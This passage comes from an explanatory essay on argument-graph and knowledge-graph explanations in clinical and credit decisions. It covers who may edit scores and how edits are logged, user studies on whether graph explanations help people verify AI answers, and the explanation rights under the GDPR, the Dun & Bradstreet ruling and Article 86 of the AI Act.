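If every value between 0.10 and 0.85 is attainable, a person can also adjust the numbers until the system gives the answer they wanted. Lowering the muscle pain score to 0.2, because of something the pharmacist learned about the patient, moves the atorvastatin claim to 0.55. Lowering the age score to 0 has the same effect under DF-QuAD, even though it denies a real risk. An algorithm that finds the smallest change needed to reverse a result would help someone acting in bad faith as much as someone correcting a mistake.

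This is why Leofante and colleagues' requirement of grounds matters. A system could refuse any score change without a reason and a source, and show the old value beside the new one, as Glassbox does. A reviewer could run the same algorithms to see which scores the result depends on most, and check those first. Glassbox also lets the model generate arguments against an edit. This gives some protection against bad edits, but the model can also reject good ones.

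### Who may change what

Correcting one patient's record affects only that patient, so a pharmacist could reasonably do it alone. Changing a rule or a shared framework affects every patient it covers, even if the change is a mistake. Before accepting such a change, a hospital could rerun past cases and list every recommendation that would be different. Rerunning them takes little computing when an ordinary program does the reasoning. The list is more informative than an overall score like ArgEval's match rate, in which improvements in some cases can offset new errors in others.

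*GroundWork* (2026) allows only a fixed set of operations to change its argument graph. The graph has one part extracted from the documents and another for the user's inquiry, and each argument records the source or context it came from. Limiting the operations makes edits easier to log and reverse, but someone still has to decide who may perform each one.

A log should record the old value, the new value, who made the change, when and why. Clancey's idea of a design rationale adds what was wrong with the earlier version. Without this history, the next pharmacist to see a score of 0.2 for muscle pain might assume it was a mistake and change it back.

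Disagreements between people are harder to handle. One pharmacist may set a score to 0.2 and another may restore it to 0.6, each with a reason. The graph can hold both reasons as arguments, but someone has to score those too. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) include among the field's open problems how to resolve disagreements, who should start a dispute and when it should end. They also ask whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments saves any time compared with working without the system.

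## What readers do with graph explanations, and what the law entitles them to

A hospital can show its pharmacists every triple, rule and source behind a drug warning, but a false warning stays in place until someone notices the mistake. Checking takes time, and readers may skip it if the explanation looks convincing.

### When an explanation helps a decision

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. One of their examples is a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that a route leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the reader has to trust the report or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the reader can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

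Fok and Weld checked this idea against 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. All five explanations that allowed verification produced such a gain. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those cases the AI's answer and confidence score produced a gain even without the explanation. Most of the 24 showed which factors had influenced a model, for instance by highlighting words. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies had come out.

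Simple arithmetic shows when checking saves time. Let s be the time it takes to solve a problem alone, c the time it takes to check an answer, and a the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the problem alone whenever the check fails, spends on average

c + (1 − a)s.

If researching a question from scratch takes s minutes and the system is right a fraction a of the time, checking its answer first saves time on average when the check takes less than a × s minutes. For example, if researching a drug interaction takes 20 minutes and the system is right 80% of the time, checking saves time if it takes less than 16 minutes. This assumes that the check always reveals whether the answer is right.

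Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important for a single decision. A sound argument for the right answer is useful even if the system found the answer in some other way. Faithfulness matters more to a pharmacist who wants to correct the system.

### A path of five triples and a graph of 300 nodes

Suppose a warning comes with this path, and each triple links to its source:

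1. the patient – is prescribed – clarithromycin
2. clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4
3. CYP3A4 – metabolises – simvastatin
4. simvastatin – can cause – muscle damage
5. muscle damage – can become – rhabdomyolysis

If each source takes a minute to read, the pharmacist can check the path in five minutes, well within the limit of 16. But the warning could be wrong even if all five triples are true, because the path doesn't show that the patient takes simvastatin. The reader has to check both that each triple is true and that the conclusion follows from them.

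A failed check is also less conclusive than a successful one. If a triple is false, this argument for the warning fails, but the two drugs might still interact in some other way.

A path in a knowledge graph cannot show that a list of antibiotics is complete. Fok and Weld similarly expect that, in a maze with three exits, people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to verify which is nearest.

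Suppose the system instead displays a connected graph of 300 nodes. It has at least 299 links, so reading every source would take about five hours. Few pharmacists would do that for one warning, and looking at the graph's overall shape doesn't verify any of the links.

Software can select a smaller part of a graph to show. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes REx, a system that groups paths by the types of entities and relations they contain, keeps one path from each group and merges the chosen paths. This leaves less to read, but the reader depends on the program's choice of paths.

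### Experts judging predicted treatments

The best-known test of graph paths with medical experts used TxGNN, a graph neural network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. Huang, Chandak and colleagues trained it on a medical knowledge graph with about eight million links (*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, 2024). A second program, the Explainer, scores how much each link matters to the predictions and shows paths between the drug and the disease.

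The Explainer's ratings seem to reflect the model well. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, TxGNN scored 0.890 with the whole graph and 0.886 with only the links rated above 0.5, which were about 15% of the total. With only the remaining links, it scored 0.628.

Twelve experts took part in the user study: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions, four of which were wrong. They saw some predictions with paths and others with only a confidence score. They were 46% more accurate (p = 0.044) and 49% more confident (p = 0.004) when they saw paths, and they took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

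The accuracy figure combines right and wrong predictions, which makes it hard to interpret. A participant who accepted half the predictions at random would be right 50% of the time on average. One who accepted all of them would be right 75% of the time, because 12 of the 16 were correct. That is a relative gain of 50% with no improvement in judgement. The experts may well have judged better with the paths, but we can't tell from the combined figure whether they did or were just more willing to agree. Huang and colleagues also report that the paths raised confidence in correct predictions, but we would need the same comparison for the four wrong ones to know whether that is good.

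Even a correct path can't verify this kind of prediction. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder that delays speech, TxGNN ranked the sedative zolpidem first. The explanation connects the drug to autism through the gene GABRG2. An expert can check those links, and zolpidem reportedly sometimes stimulates people with brain injuries. But showing that the drug helps patients with Kleefstra syndrome would take a clinical trial.

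### Finding planted mistakes

Two later experiments used problems with known answers and deliberately included wrong explanations. The graphs in both came from a language model's reasoning, so the experiments test the graph format, not the value of triples with sources.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine contained a planted error. Each student saw one of four formats:

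| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The second column is more informative than the first, where a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. It shows a large gain over plain text, but the graph may account for little of it. All three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem, coloured variables and controls for moving through the solution, and students' accuracy in judging solutions did not differ significantly between them. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

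*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison between graphs and text. The graphs showed premises and conclusions connected by support and objection links, and the text version had the same content under headings and bullet points. The 204 participants solved either word puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, or picture puzzles, in which they continued a visual pattern. Each person answered 15 questions, and after each one saw an explanation and could change their answer. Five of the explanations supported a wrong answer.

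On the word puzzles, people with graphs followed the wrong explanations 14.4 percentage points less often than people with text, and replaced a wrong answer from the AI with the right one 12.7 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard questions, where the differences were 19.9 and 18.2 points. It was concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but these people also became more likely to reject correct explanations.

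On the picture puzzles, the graphs led people to correct the AI's mistakes less often, by 23.3 points, and to reject its correct answers more often, by 18.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking was harder because participants had to translate between the pictures and an abstract graph. A drug path is more like the word puzzles, because each link is a statement that someone can compare with a sentence in a label.

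### What readers prefer

In the same experiment, people found text more satisfying on the word puzzles and graphs more satisfying on the picture puzzles, although in each case the other format served them better. A hospital that chose its interface by asking pharmacists which one they liked could therefore choose the less useful one.

Studies of formal logic also suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they understand a format. *STL* (2023) tested how well people understood formal specifications, which state precisely how a machine should behave. Participants tended to prefer text to trees or raw formulas, but format made no significant difference to their performance.

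There is less evidence about proofs from ontologies. *In the Head of the Beholder* reports studies that compared proofs drawn as trees with proofs written as text, and also varied their length and interactivity. The results did not support the main hypothesis, that different groups of people understand different formats better. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics. They compared proofs from two programs. Five found the first program's proofs easier to understand, three found the second's easier, and two saw no difference. Such interviews can improve a tool, but they don't show whether a pharmacist with a justification like {t1, t2, r} would catch more false warnings.

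The knowledge engineers Zhang and colleagues interviewed found existing explanations too complex and not informative enough, and strongly preferred natural language. Writing justifications as sentences would meet that preference, but if a language model writes them, someone has to check that they match the triples.

### When a plausible graph wins too much trust

Fok and Weld cite several earlier experiments in which people trusted an AI's advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. An explanation can also anchor people's judgement if they see it before forming their own view. It can therefore make people more accurate when the AI is usually right and less accurate when the AI is usually wrong, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

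Experience with knowledge graphs doesn't reliably protect people from this. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied 14 practitioners using LinkQ. This system uses a language model to translate questions into formal queries and draws each query as a small graph. The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They told participants to expect mistakes, and the interface displayed caution icons.

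Participants who knew graphs well inspected the queries carefully. But if a query looked the way they expected, they generally believed the answer, even when it was wrong. One was certain, before running a query, that its answer would be correct. Participants with little graph experience almost never looked at the queries before running them. Four of the 14 accepted answers without further checks, and some invented reasons why a wrong answer might be right.

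The study had no comparison group without the drawings, so it can't show how much trust the drawings added. On their own initiative, seven participants followed links to the entries behind an answer, and five asked further questions to cross-check it. Nobody used the graph of results as their main view, because they all preferred the table.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among five graduate students who checked answers about food and disease. The researchers had planted errors, for example by swapping the meanings of positive and negative correlations in the prompts. Participants usually read the answer first and then searched the tables of triples for matching words. One stopped after verifying "a couple of strings of information".

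The researchers then built an interface that summarises the retrieved evidence first and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm they have checked the evidence. Six food scientists tried it, this time without planted errors. Some looked at the evidence first, as intended, but one found the delay confusing and two sometimes overlooked the box. Users can also tick the box without checking the evidence.

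The links to sources were more clearly useful. One participant doubted a triple stating that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source sentence described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. When another search found little about heart disease because the system had matched the term to "pulmonary heart disease", the same participant corrected the match and ran the search again.

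In both cases, the participant already knew enough to be suspicious. Lee and colleagues point out that an interface gives no warning when the retrieved material lacks a fact the user doesn't know. They do not claim that their interface improves checking; showing that would take a controlled comparison.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives rights to the person whose data an organisation processes. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation even if the pharmacist does not.

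Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law permits it. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

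Article 15 lets people ask for their data and, if the organisation got the data from someone else, for any available information about the source. For decisions covered by Article 22, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the person to what extent changes in the data would have led to a different result might be enough.

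A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling the method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Loomis, who could not see the formula behind his COMPAS score, had no such procedure in Wisconsin.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the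 GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. Anyone relying on that date should check the Act's current text, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal covered parts of Chapter III and did not directly postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so postponing that rule could leave the Article 86 right with little practical effect until then.

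The drug warning would probably fall outside several of these provisions, which apply more clearly to a refused loan. If a doctor considers the warning and then decides, the decision is not solely automated. Annex III also doesn't cover ordinary prescribing advice, because the Act mostly deals with medical software through its rules on regulated products.

### What a graph can supply

| Duty | What a graph can contribute | What may still be missing |
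|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person's data, their sources and the rules used | An intelligible account of a learned score |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A specific fact or rule to dispute | A person with the authority to change the decision |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A short justification, and new results for changed data | Evidence that the displayed steps produced the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A record of what the system contributed | How much weight the human decision-maker gave it |

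A lender's graph might record an applicant's income, debts and employment, each with a source. If a written rule refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income, the lender can state the rule and the two figures, and calculate what level of debt would have changed the result. That comes close to the explanation the Court described. Printing several hundred connected triples would fall short for much the same reason a complex formula does.

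Suppose a graph neural network turns the same facts into a score of 0.55, and the lender's rule is to refuse anyone below 0.60. The lender can still give a valid justification by citing the score and the threshold, but the applicant won't learn from it how the facts led to 0.55. The lender also can't treat the final rule as the only decision that matters, because the Court held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

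A path chosen after the decision might not fill this gap, because the Court asked for the procedure actually applied. A path included in a language model's prompt might not fill it either, unless the lender has shown by testing that the decision depends on that path.

The lender could, however, rerun the scoring model with different data and tell the applicant that €5,000 less debt would have led to acceptance. This may satisfy the Court's suggestion even if nobody can read the model, so the law doesn't require a knowledge graph. But the rerun wouldn't help an applicant whose file includes a debt belonging to someone with the same name. It would show that the debt mattered, while a provenance record could show which document the debt came from and that the lender had merged two people into one node.
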